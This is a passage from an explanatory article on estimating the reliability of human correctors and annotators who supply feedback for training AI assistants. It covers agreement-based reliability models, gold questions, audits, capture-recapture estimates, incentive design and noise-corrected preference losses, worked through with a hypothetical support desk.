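| 1 and 2 | 0.9 × 74% + 10% = 76.6% | 0.532 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.9 × 66% + 10% = 69.4% | 0.388 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.9 × 62% + 10% = 65.8% | 0.316 |

The same formula now gives:

| Operator | a² | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.532 × 0.388 / 0.316 = 0.653 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.532 × 0.316 / 0.388 = 0.433 | 83% | 72% |
| 3 | 0.388 × 0.316 / 0.532 = 0.230 | 74% | 63% |

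All three operators got worse, but two of the accuracy estimates went up. More data would not correct the estimates, because three independent operators with accuracies of 90%, 83% and 74% would agree with one another at exactly these rates.

A fourth operator allows a partial check on whether errors are independent. If they are, c₁₂ × c₃₄, c₁₃ × c₂₄ and c₁₄ × c₂₃ must all be equal, because each is the product of the same four a's. Adding an operator who is right 60% of the time on the uncopied items gives 0.092, 0.081 and 0.077 instead, so the errors are not independent. However, detecting differences that small would take many shared items. If the four operators were equally accurate, the products would match despite the copying.

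A more obvious remedy is to have somebody judge the request without seeing the draft, but having only one such person makes the estimates worse. If operator 3 works without the draft and has a 70% chance of being right on every item, the formula estimates the three operators' accuracies at 93%, 81% and 64%, when the true figures are 81%, 72% and 70%. Whenever the other two copy a mistake that operator 3 doesn't make, the disagreement lowers the formula's estimate for operator 3. If operators 2 and 3 both work without the draft, the formula gives the correct accuracy for all three. It therefore works only if at most one person in each group of three is exposed to the shared mistake.

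Carelessness causes a similar problem. Three operators who accept every draft without reading it agree 100% of the time, so they get a perfect score from the formula. If 20% of the drafts are wrong, their accuracy is 80% and their catch rate is zero. The full Dawid-Skene model can't detect this either, because the data would look the same if every draft were right.

### Reliability in comparisons

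When correctors compare two answers, there may be no right or wrong label, only a difference in quality. The usual approach takes the formula for training reward models, known as the Bradley-Terry formula, and adds a reliability β for each corrector. With u again standing for an answer's hidden quality, corrector j prefers A to B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βⱼ(u_A − u_B))).

When A is better by one point, a corrector with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time and one with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time. A corrector with β = 0 picks at random, and one with a negative β tends to pick the worse answer. Training fits the scores and the reliabilities together, so people whose choices match the estimated scores get a higher β. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every quality gap and halving every β leaves the probabilities unchanged. Developers can set the scale by holding the average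 β at 1.

This formula assumes that people make most of their mistakes on close calls. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) also describes a model in which each person reports the opposite of the expected choice at a fixed rate. For a gap of four points, a corrector with β = 1 picks the better answer 98% of the time, but only 89% if they also reverse 10% of their choices. The second model is better for misplaced clicks, because they happen on easy items too. Without it, a few slips on obvious cases can make a good judge look unreliable.

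A single β also can't describe someone who knows one subject but not another. Suppose the answers being compared differ in quality by one point, and an operator picks the better one 95% of the time on refunds but guesses on tax invoices. The right β is about 3 for refunds and 0 for invoices. If the operator handles equal numbers of each, overall accuracy is 72.5%, which corresponds to a β of about 1. Training with that value would give the refund choices too little weight and treat the invoice guesses as evidence.

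Liu and colleagues' statistical survey describes two ways around this: letting β vary with the type of request, or predicting it from facts about the annotator. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2013) worked on the same problem for ordinary labels in *Learning from multiple annotators with varying expertise*. *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (2019) goes furthest, using a neural network to predict from the item and the annotator's identity whether that person will label the item correctly. Other researchers have used signs of difficulty such as clicks and time spent, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). Time spent would not have worked as a sign of difficulty in the emissions experiment.

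The extra detail costs data. Fifty operators and twenty subjects make a thousand reliabilities to estimate, many of them from a handful of events.

### What reliability estimates add to training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tested whether estimating annotators' reliability improves a language model. They used two public collections of human preferences. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four of its 227 annotators, and HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons with several judgments each. They fitted a Dawid-Skene model with three labels (A is better, B is better, or a tie) and took the most probable label for each comparison. They then dropped the ties and gave more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed.

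They trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. The baselines used the same methods but gave every annotator's vote equal weight. Both benchmarks measure how often an automatic judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 general requests, with a correction for answer length, and Arena-Hard has 500 harder ones. Before this training, Llama scored 30.3% and 36.9% respectively. Its scores afterwards were:

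| Data and training method | AlpacaEval 2, equal votes | AlpacaEval 2, with reliability | Arena-Hard, equal votes | Arena-Hard, with reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 36.1% | 37.6% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8% | 31.8% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6% | 40.3% | 6.1% | 26.1% |
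| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7% | 38.8% | 40.0% | 41.8% |

Across both models, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose in all twelve comparisons and the Arena-Hard score in ten, typically by about two points. The largest gains came where ordinary training had failed badly. With SimPO on HelpSteer2, the new method raised Llama's Arena-Hard score by 20 points, but the score was still well below the untrained model's.

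It's less clear that the gains come from knowing who is reliable. With equal votes, 12% of the MultiPref comparisons were ties. Using the reliability estimates raised that to 29%, and the researchers removed all the ties. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on fewer contested pairs. Huang and colleagues also tried removing the judgments that annotators had marked as unsure. This helped less than their method, but it removed only 4% of the judgments. A fairer comparison would drop as many pairs as their method does, choosing those with the closest votes.

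The HelpSteer2 results add to this doubt. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated everyone listed first for a comparison as one person, everyone listed second as another, and so on. They point out that use of the scale does differ between positions. But the method improved scores there too, even though a position is only weakly linked to a person, so much of the improvement may come from filtering.

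### Disagreement without error

All of these methods assume that when two people disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreements in the same two collections. Annotators clearly preferred opposite answers, or at least one side felt strongly, in about 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. The researchers then read samples of these cases and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per case.

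Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Unclear requests played a part in about a fifth of each. Errors in the answers, which a reliability model is meant to handle, appeared in only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Sorting the disagreements took some judgment, and the researchers agreed with each other moderately (a kappa of almost 0.6). But the gap between taste and error is large enough that some misclassification would not close it.

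Suppose three of five operators always prefer the longer reply and the other two always prefer the shorter one. Nobody has made a mistake, but the Dawid-Skene model would give the first three an accuracy of 100% and the other two zero. A method that allows negative reliability would even count the two operators' votes for short replies as votes for long ones.

Whether to use a reliability model therefore depends on what the correctors are contributing. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who provide evidence about some matter from those whose preferences have authority in themselves. An operator who corrects the refund period in an assistant's answer from ten days to five is providing evidence and can be wrong, while a user who asks for shorter answers is the authority on that preference. The paper notes that Anthropic's early work on human feedback let workers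 interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not select them by how often they agreed.

Asking the same person the same question twice would catch some people who have no real view, but not those who understand the question differently from others. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative". This annotator will answer consistently but keep disagreeing with a colleague who reads it as "emotionally supportive". The remedy is a clearer question, because a lower β would just discard one of the two readings.

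Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range for contested answers. This made the models noticeably better at distinguishing pairs of answers that people disagreed about from pairs they agreed about. It would be easier for a support desk to record factual corrections separately from style changes and estimate a corrector's reliability only from the factual ones.

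### Too few events per person

Many correctors give too little feedback for their reliability to be estimated individually, even when there is a right answer. Huang and colleagues found that the annotators with the lowest reliability scores, below 0.4, were mostly people who had judged very few comparisons, so their scores reflected a lack of data more than poor work.

The usual solution is to pull each person's estimate towards the group average, and to pull harder when there is less data. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses the standard formula:

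estimate = w × (the person's own figure) + (1 − w) × (the group average), where w = τ² / (τ² + V).

τ² measures how much people's true accuracy varies, and V measures the uncertainty in one person's observed accuracy. Suppose operators average 80% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a new operator has been right on 6 of 10 judgments. For simplicity, assume the correct answers to those 10 are known. Then τ² = 0.01 and V = 0.8 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.016, so w is 0.38 and the estimate is 72%. If the operator is still at 60% after 200 judgments, w rises to 0.93 and the estimate falls to 61%.

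Raj tested the approach on 1,394 people from the PRISM collection of chatbot ratings. The typical error in predicting a person's ratings was 25.5 points out of 100 with one formula for everybody, 23.7 with a separate formula for each person, and 23.3 after pulling the separate formulas towards the average. Most of the improvement came from using a separate formula for each person. These formulas capture that some people give higher scores than others or use more of the scale, which is narrower than reliability. They did not change which of two answers the model predicted a person would prefer.

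Raj found little support for grouping people by background, though doing so would be convenient for a company with millions of occasional users. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender was detectably related to how people used the scale, and it explained under 2% of the variation.

The starting assumption about reliability matters a lot for newcomers. *E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on recognizing emotions, estimates each annotator's reliability separately for each emotional dimension, with a starting assumption that averages 83%. That may suit recruited annotators, but it would mean trusting anonymous users before there was any evidence that they were reliable.

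### Reliability that changes

A corrector's reliability also changes over time, as people improve, tire or fall out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning, which means their overcorrection rate, in the terms used here, rose from 17% to 28%. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in an image-labelling project who had passed its attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

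The simplest way to track changing reliability is to give recent events more weight. In Bonald and Combes' streaming method, each new item contributes a fixed share of the running agreement rate, so older items count for less and less. A larger share makes the estimate respond faster but also makes it noisier. They simulated ten labellers whose error rates rose and fell between 0 and 50% about every 630 items. A share of 3%, roughly equivalent to remembering the last 33 items, tracked the changes well. When reliability changes more slowly, the best share is smaller and the estimates are more accurate, but by their formula, changes have to be eight times slower to halve the estimation error.

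Another approach treats reliability as a hidden state that changes slightly from one item to the next. In *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010) kept many guesses about each annotator's current accuracy and gave more weight to those that fitted the latest labels. They report that this tracked true accuracy quite well without any known answers. Mou and colleagues train a neural network to track the hidden state, and use it to decide whether an expert or a model should handle the next case. Their network needs data on whether the expert's recent answers were correct, so it suits jobs where the correct answer emerges later, such as a diagnosis that a further test confirms.

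None of these methods handles a change in the correct answer well. Suppose the refund period changes on Monday and only two of ten operators read the announcement. By Tuesday those two disagree with everyone else, and their estimated reliability on refunds falls because they give the new, correct answer. It recovers only once most of their colleagues start using the new period.

### How much needs a second review

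Every method based on agreement needs some items that more than one person has judged. A reward model can partly avoid this requirement by comparing a person's choices with those other people made on similar requests. But this still measures agreement with the crowd, so it has all the problems described above, and it adds the model's mistakes about which requests are similar.

No fixed percentage of second reviews is enough in every case, because precision depends on how many items each corrector shares with others. A rough calculation is possible for the example support desk, with 1,000 drafts a day. Suppose it has 20 operators, who average 80% accuracy and make independent errors, and second reviews go to random colleagues. Estimating one operator's accuracy to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 230 shared drafts. Getting within 5 points takes about 930. Each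 second review counts for two operators, so the share of drafts that need one is 20 × 230 / 2, or 20 × 930 / 2, divided by the number of drafts in the period:

| Period | Within 10 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 33% | More than every draft |
| 30 days | 8% | 31% |
| 90 days | 3% | 10% |

A desk that retrains weekly can't get a precise new estimate of each operator's reliability every time, so it has to rely on older data and accept that the estimates may be out of date. A morning dip like the radiologists' wouldn't show up in any one operator's data, but it might if the desk pooled everyone's shared drafts by hour of the shift.

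These are close to minimum figures. Separate estimates for ten equally common subjects would take ten times as many second reviews. Estimating the catch rate alone would take roughly five times as many, since only one draft in five is wrong. The pairs also have to vary, because if two operators only check each other's work, there is no way to tell which of them is more reliable. Seeing the same draft inflates the estimates, so some items need two people to answer without seeing it.

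Under the same assumptions, testing an operator on one item with a known answer reveals about as much about that operator as four shared drafts do, and copied mistakes don't distort the test.

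## What can checks against known answers establish?

Agreement between operators cannot reveal a mistake they all make, so a company also needs some answers it knows to be right. It can plant gold questions, which are items with known answers, among an operator's ordinary work. It can ask an expert to review a random sample of finished work. Or it can wait for the outcome, such as whether the customer reopens the ticket or returns the purchase.

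### Planting drafts with known answers

A gold question should look to the operator like any other draft. A set needs both planted wrong drafts, to measure the catch rate, and planted right ones, to measure the overcorrection rate. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) describes a project that paid online workers to check a program's output. Its gold questions included both "yes" and "no" answers so that nobody could pass by always giving the same one. Gold questions can serve as an entrance quiz, or the company can hide one in each batch and discard the batch if the worker gets it wrong. The paper cites advice that 10–20% of all items should be gold questions, which would mean at least 100 planted drafts a day at the example support desk.

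Suppose an operator fixes 35 of 50 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of 56% to 81%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true figure about 95% of the time. If the operator also changes 5 of 100 correct drafts, the interval for the overcorrection rate is 2% to 11%. Even this narrower range leaves the share of harmful corrections uncertain. If 20% of drafts are wrong and the catch rate is 70%, anywhere from 11% to 39% of this operator's corrections would do harm.

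The result also depends on which errors the company plants. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught misspelled numbers far more often than figures that broke the rules, so a company that planted only misspellings would badly overestimate how well its operators catch errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which counted how many planted errors AI reviewers found in scientific papers, found that results also vary by field. On astrophysics papers, a system called Skepthical found 71% of the errors and a structured version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 61%. On machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 found 81% and Skepthical 77%, a gap that could be due to chance. The safest source of planted errors is probably the assistant's own recent mistakes, although this leaves out any that nobody has noticed yet.

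### What a random audit proves

An audit avoids this problem because it counts errors that really occurred. If an expert checks 300 drafts that operators accepted and finds 12 wrong, the estimated error rate among accepted drafts is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%. If the expert finds no errors, the true rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate an audit of 300 drafts would find none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

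Smaller samples give much less precise estimates of the error rate. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, calculated the margin of error for audits of 1,000-label batches. When 5% of the labels are wrong, checking 100 gives an estimate of 5% plus or minus 4 percentage points, and checking 200 narrows the margin to 2.75 points. They report that most projects choose a sample size without justifying it and publish a single figure with no margin of error.

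These margins hold only for a random sample. If the expert checks the drafts that customers complained about, the error rate will look too high. Software that searches for likely mistakes is useful for fixing them, but Klie and colleagues warn that it gives a biased estimate of how many there are. Five messages in one conversation may all repeat the same error, so it's better to sample whole conversations and count each as right or wrong.

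The sample must also include drafts that nobody changed. An expert who reviewed only the 180 corrections from the example desk's first day would find 140 good ones and 40 harmful ones, but none of the 60 errors that operators missed. Suppose a desk accepts 820 of every 1,000 drafts, and an audit finds that 140 of the 180 changes fixed a real error. If 4% of the accepted drafts are wrong, operators missed about 33 errors and the catch rate is 140 / (140 + 33), or 81%. Under the 2.3% to 6.9% interval for that error rate, operators missed between 19 and 57 errors, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 71% to 88%.

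A company that retrains often can easily misread a series of audits. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the share of errors among answers that a check lets through, which for a support desk becomes

errors among unchanged drafts = q × (1 − r) / (share of drafts left unchanged).

On the first day this is 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.82, or 7.3%. If retraining later halves the assistant's error rate to 10% and the operators don't change, the figure falls to 3.4%. The audit would then seem to show that operators had become more careful, when only the drafts had improved. The company has to calculate the catch rate each time to tell whether the operators or the drafts have changed.

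Deciding whether a batch of feedback is good enough to train on takes fewer checks than estimating its error rate. Klie and colleagues do this with acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing. The company sets two limits, for example that 2% wrong labels is acceptable and 5% is too many. An expert then inspects items one at a time until the evidence clearly favors accepting or rejecting the batch. In simulations on labelled film reviews, 2.0% of which had the wrong label, this took 155 checks on average, while estimating the error rate to within two percentage points took between 260 and 501. The method saves fewer checks when the true rate lies between the two limits, and with these settings a bad batch still had up to a 20% chance of passing.

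None of these figures allow for mistakes by the expert. If the expert notices only 80% of the errors, 12 observed errors imply about 15 real ones, and a larger sample will not reveal the difference. The expert should work out the answer before seeing the draft, to avoid copying its mistakes.

### Estimating the errors that two reviewers missed

A second reviewer makes it possible to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose two experts separately check the same drafts. The first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, including 24 that the first also found. Together they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 errors.

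The first expert found 24 of the second's 30 errors, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. If 40 errors are 80% of the total, the total is 50, so both experts missed about four. The mathematician George Pólya proposed this method for proofreaders in 1975. With a and b for the two counts and c for the overlap, the formula is

total errors ≈ a × b / c = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

In *Cardinalities in proofreading*, Klazar (2025) proved that the estimate is usually close when there are many errors and the two proofreaders work independently. Epidemiologists use a slightly different version for small samples. *Hepatitis A surveillance* used it to estimate how many people had the disease from two sets of records. Here, that formula gives 49.8 errors, plus or minus 5.4. The experts have already found 46, so they missed between zero and nine.

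The estimate is too low when both experts miss errors for the same reason. Suppose the drafts contain another 20 errors about a refund rule that both experts misremember. Neither expert flags them, so the three counts stay the same and the formula still gives 50, although the real total is 70. The first expert's actual catch rate is then 57%, not the estimated 80%.

The estimate can be wrong even if the experts share no mistaken belief. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) defines independence as one person's finding an item not affecting the other's chance of finding it. This isn't quite enough to make the estimate accurate, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose there are 50 easy errors, each of which either expert has a 90% chance of finding, and 50 hard ones with a 30% chance. On average, each expert finds 60 errors, 45 of which the other also finds. The formula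 gives 60 × 60 / 45 = 80, although there are 100 errors and neither expert has influenced the other.

The same difficulty affects counts of diseases and deaths. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for reporting it elsewhere, so cases missing from one set of records are likely to be missing from another. Checking whether two sources are related requires a third source. But a third expert who learned the same wrong refund rule would not help, so at least one reviewer should have different training or use different information.

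An AI reviewer might differ enough from a human one. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of scientific papers flagged largely different paragraphs. But if two reviewers tend to look for different things, their findings overlap less than independent reviewers' would, and the formula overestimates the total. False alarms also inflate the estimate. If each expert in the first example had also flagged five correct drafts, with none in common, the formula would give 45 × 35 / 24, or about 66 errors. Somebody therefore has to confirm each finding before counting it.

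### Outcomes that arrive later

A later outcome can provide information that neither the operator nor the customer had at the time. A failed booking like those in Kongsilp's simulation eventually becomes obvious, and the customer will probably complain.

Most outcomes are only loosely connected to whether the answer was right. Suppose that customers reopen 30% of tickets after a wrong answer and 5% after a right one, perhaps because they have a new question. On the example desk's first day, customers received 100 wrong answers and 900 right ones, so they would reopen 30 tickets with wrong answers and 45 with right ones. Treating every reopened ticket as an error would be wrong 60% of the time and would miss 70 of the 100 wrong answers.

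Reopened tickets are more useful for tracking the desk as a whole. With these figures, the share of tickets that customers reopen is 5% plus a quarter of the error rate. If that share fell from 7.5% to 7%, the error rate would have fallen from 10% to 8%. But the company needs an audit to learn the 30% and 5%, and it should repeat the audit occasionally because customers' habits change.

Outcomes also arrive late. If a company waits 30 days to see whether customers reopen their tickets, an assistant that retrains weekly will have gone through about four versions, and one that retrains every five hours through 144. The outcome reflects only the answer that the customer received. If an operator rewrote a draft and the customer was satisfied, nobody learns whether the original would have worked just as well, so outcomes are of little use for identifying unnecessary corrections.

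### Paying people to be careful

Checks can influence how carefully people work if their pay depends on the results. Two related papers from 2025 study this for annotators who compare answers from language models. The first, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), argues that a company cannot judge annotators by how well the trained model performs, because training mixes data from many people and the results are late and noisy. The company has to check a sample of each person's work instead.

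The paper uses a principal-agent model, which economists apply when one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for effort that the principal can't observe. Here the annotator gives full attention to a share η of the comparisons and answers the rest at random. A higher η takes more effort. The company bases the annotator's pay on checks of n comparisons, and the annotator chooses the η that best balances pay against effort.

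One way to check is to compare the annotator's choices with an expert's. Let p be the chance that a careful annotator prefers answer A, and pₑ the chance that the expert does. Then

agreement with the expert = (1 + cη) / 2, where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½).

Checking annotators against an expert's answers works badly for matters of taste. If 60% of careful people would choose A and the expert also has a 60% chance of choosing it, c is only 0.04. A perfectly careful annotator then agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and one who answers at random agrees 50% of the time. On three of the four preference collections that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator to judge the annotator reasonably reliably. They point out that if an annotator produces 1,000 comparisons a week, the company might as well pay the expert to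 do the annotating.

Their alternative is self-consistency, which means giving people some comparisons twice and checking whether they choose the same answer. The formula becomes

agreement with oneself = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2,

where δ is the share of comparisons on which even a careful person has no stable preference and guesses. If δ is 0.1, a careful annotator repeats the same choice 95% of the time and a coin-flipper 50%, which is a much clearer difference. The size of δ is an assumption, though, and the inconsistent ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found suggest that it may be large for some kinds of question.

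Self-consistency is a good test of attention but not of knowledge, because someone with a mistaken belief will repeat the same bad correction and get a perfect score. Someone who always clicks the answer on the left will also get a perfect score, unless the company swaps the two answers the second time. A support desk should therefore use experts or gold questions to check factual corrections, and should repeat questions only to check preferences.

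The paper's main theorems compare two ways to pay annotators. Under a bonus scheme, annotators get a fixed extra sum if they pass the check. Under linear pay, the amount rises with the share of checked items that they pass. Liu and colleagues measure how much worse off the company is than if it could see η directly. For large n, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a bonus and to 1/n with linear pay. They also prove that no other payment scheme improves on the 1/n rate. By these formulas, checking 400 items instead of 100 cuts the loss to about 44% of what it was with a bonus and to 25% with linear pay.

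The bonus does worse because annotators respond to it. An annotator who knows that the check is accurate can save effort by aiming only slightly above the pass mark, which keeps some risk of failing. People dislike uncertain pay, so the company has to offer more to make up for that risk. If η were instead fixed well above the pass mark, more checks would quickly make failure almost impossible. The result also depends on annotators disliking uncertain pay. If they cared only about their average pay, suitable linear pay would reach the ideal however few items the company checked.

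The follow-up, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), extends the bonus result to a wider range of checks, including numerical scores. Its main theorem is that even under the best-designed bonus, uncertainty about who passes, as measured by the variance, shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). One advantage of bonuses, according to the paper, is that the pass mark gives the company clearer control over how carefully people work.

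The paper concludes from its theory that a gold question needs an answer that careful people agree on, since a wrong answer to a close call is weak evidence of low effort. The question must also look like the others, or people will save their effort for the gold questions. To find suitable questions, Liu and colleagues use a reward model to pick the comparisons it is most certain about, and suggest that experts then review them. On most of six preference datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded one in over 90% of the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about. This method seems reasonable for measuring attention, but it leaves out questions on which the reward model is unsure or confidently wrong, and corrections on those questions may be the most valuable.

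They tested the rules on 90 people from the research platform Prolific, who each chose the safer response in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were gold questions, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people these looked like the others. The remaining 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to choose a particular response. The researchers then measured accuracy on the other seven questions:

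| Type of gold question | Passed both | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated careful people from careless ones slightly better. But with seven questions each, one answer changes a person's accuracy by 14 points, so the gap between 11.1 and 7.0 could easily be chance. The experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it. The small bonus that Beck and colleagues tested made no meaningful difference.

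### Limits in production

Gold questions stop working when people recognize them. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that if a large batch contains only a few gold questions, workers can identify them together and pay more attention to them. This risk is especially high at a support desk, where operators talk to each other. They may also notice that a planted request didn't come from a real customer. The company could instead plant an error in a draft reply to a real customer, but its software would then have to block the reply if the operator missed the error.

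Each additional question requires paying for another reliable answer. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that companies often turn to crowds because correct answers are hard to get, and mentions having experts validate selected answers afterwards as an alternative. Regular audits could both check answers and supply new gold questions, since each audited draft can become one. At five minutes per draft, an audit of 300 takes 25 hours. That is feasible for a desk as a whole, but auditing 300 drafts for each of its 20 operators would take 500 hours.

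Known answers also go out of date, so an old gold question can penalize operators who follow a new policy. The company can reduce this risk by linking each question to the policy it depends on and withdrawing the question when that policy changes. Planted errors go out of date too, because a retrained assistant makes different mistakes from the version that supplied them. A high catch rate on last year's errors may therefore be a poor predictor of how well operators catch this week's.

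Feedback from ordinary users is the hardest to check. A company can't easily insert a question with a known answer into someone's own conversation, and most people would not answer one for free. Many users give too little feedback for the company to judge them individually, and because they are unpaid, it can't withhold a bonus for careless ratings. An expert can audit a random sample of their ratings to estimate how often a thumbs-up follows a correct answer, but this works only for matters of fact.

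## How should training discount corrections that may be wrong?

A company can use audits and gold questions to estimate how often its corrections are wrong, but not to identify which unchecked ones are wrong. If the errors are random, adjusting the training formula for the estimated error rate cancels their effect on average, but this takes more data. The same adjustment can make the assistant worse if the errors cluster on particular kinds of answer.

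### Cancelling random errors

The flip rate ε is the share of preference pairs that favor the worse answer. Suppose these pairs occur at random. On the example desk's first day, 40 of the 180 corrections did harm, so ε was 22%.

Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the model's predictions fit the records. For one pair it is −log P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the recorded order. Let L be the loss on the true order and L′ the loss on the reverse. Ordinary training lowers (1 − ε)L + εL′ on average, so the flipped pairs pull the model towards the wrong answers. The corrected loss is

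[(1 − ε) × loss on the recorded order − ε × loss on the reverse] / (1 − 2ε).

With probability 1 − ε the record is right, and the part in square brackets is (1 − ε)L − εL′. With probability ε the record is flipped, and that part is (1 − ε)L′ − εL. Multiplying each by its probability and adding gives

(1 − ε)²L − ε(1 − ε)L′ + ε(1 − ε)L′ − ε²L = (1 − 2ε)L.

The L′ terms cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves L, the loss that clean data would have given.

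For example, if the model gives the better answer an 80% chance, L is 0.22 and L′ is 1.61. With ε = 20%, the corrected loss is −0.24 when the record is right and 2.07 when it is flipped. The average is 0.8 × (−0.24) + 0.2 × 2.07 = 0.22, which equals L.

The idea comes from research on classifiers trained with unreliable labels. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) credits it to a 2013 paper by Natarajan and colleagues, who called it the method of unbiased estimators. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) extended it to any number of labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applied it to direct preference optimization (DPO) and showed that it also works for training reward models. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) applied it to another form of DPO.

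Some developers use a milder formula, conservative DPO, which adds the reverse loss instead of subtracting it and leaves out the division. This stops the model from becoming too certain, but it doesn't remove the errors. With 20% of pairs flipped, the conservative loss averages 0.68L + 0.32L′, the same as ordinary training with 32% flipped.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared the methods by training a small model, GPT-2 Large, to complete film reviews in a positive tone. They flipped 40% of the preferences at random and scored the results with a separate sentiment model. After 1,000 training steps, the average score was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with the conservative version and 0.99 with the corrected loss, the same as with clean data. When they trained a reward model first, the corresponding scores were 0.78, 0.87 and 0.94.

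They also used real preference data from Anthropic, where nobody knew the flip rate. They tried four assumed rates and got the best results with 10%. With Llama-2-7B, ordinary DPO raised the model's win rate by 46% over its starting point, and the corrected loss raised it by 51%. This is a more realistic test than the film reviews, and the gain from the correction is much smaller.

### What the correction costs

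Cancelling errors on average does not restore the information they destroyed. Among n pairs, right ones outnumber flipped ones by about (1 − 2ε)n, while chance variation in that number grows only with √n. Keeping the same ratio of signal to noise therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs:

| Flip rate | Data needed, compared with clean data |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
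| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

At the example desk's 22% error rate, the multiple is 3.2, so 180 corrections are worth about 56 clean ones. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same multiple from a guarantee about a simplified kind of model, so it is only a rough guide for a large assistant. By this measure, their 10,000 film-review pairs were worth about 400 clean ones. That was apparently enough to judge whether a review sounds positive, but it might not be enough to learn a company's refund rules.

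The corrected loss can also cause problems in training. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that it can be negative even when the original loss can't, as in the example above. A model can keep lowering it by becoming more certain of the recorded order, because the loss on the reverse order is subtracted and can grow without limit. If the data contain many similar pairs, the flipped ones counteract this, but a large model can memorize individual pairs, including the flipped ones. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* suggests a more cautious correction that treats the labels as somewhat cleaner than estimated.

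### When the errors depend on the answer

The calculation so far assumed that every pair has the same flip rate and that the company knows it. If the company assumes a rate e but the true rate is ε, the corrected loss averages

[(1 − ε − e)L + (ε − e)L′] / (1 − 2e).

The second term disappears only when e = ε. This matters even if the company has measured its overall rate perfectly, because the rate may differ between topics. Suppose that all 40 of the desk's harmful corrections concern a refund rule that the operators misremember, and that they made 10 good corrections on the same topic. The company applies the overall rate of 22% everywhere:

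| Topic | Corrections | True flip rate | Weight on true order | Weight on reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 50 | 80% | −0.04 | 1.04 |
| Everything else | 130 | 0% | 1.40 | −0.40 |
| Average | 180 | 22% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The averages are exactly right, but the correction for error gets both refunds and the other topics wrong. Without it, the weights for refunds would have been 0.20 and 0.80. The correction removes the small influence of the 10 good refund corrections and trains the model more strongly on the operators' mistake. It also makes the model too certain on the other topics.

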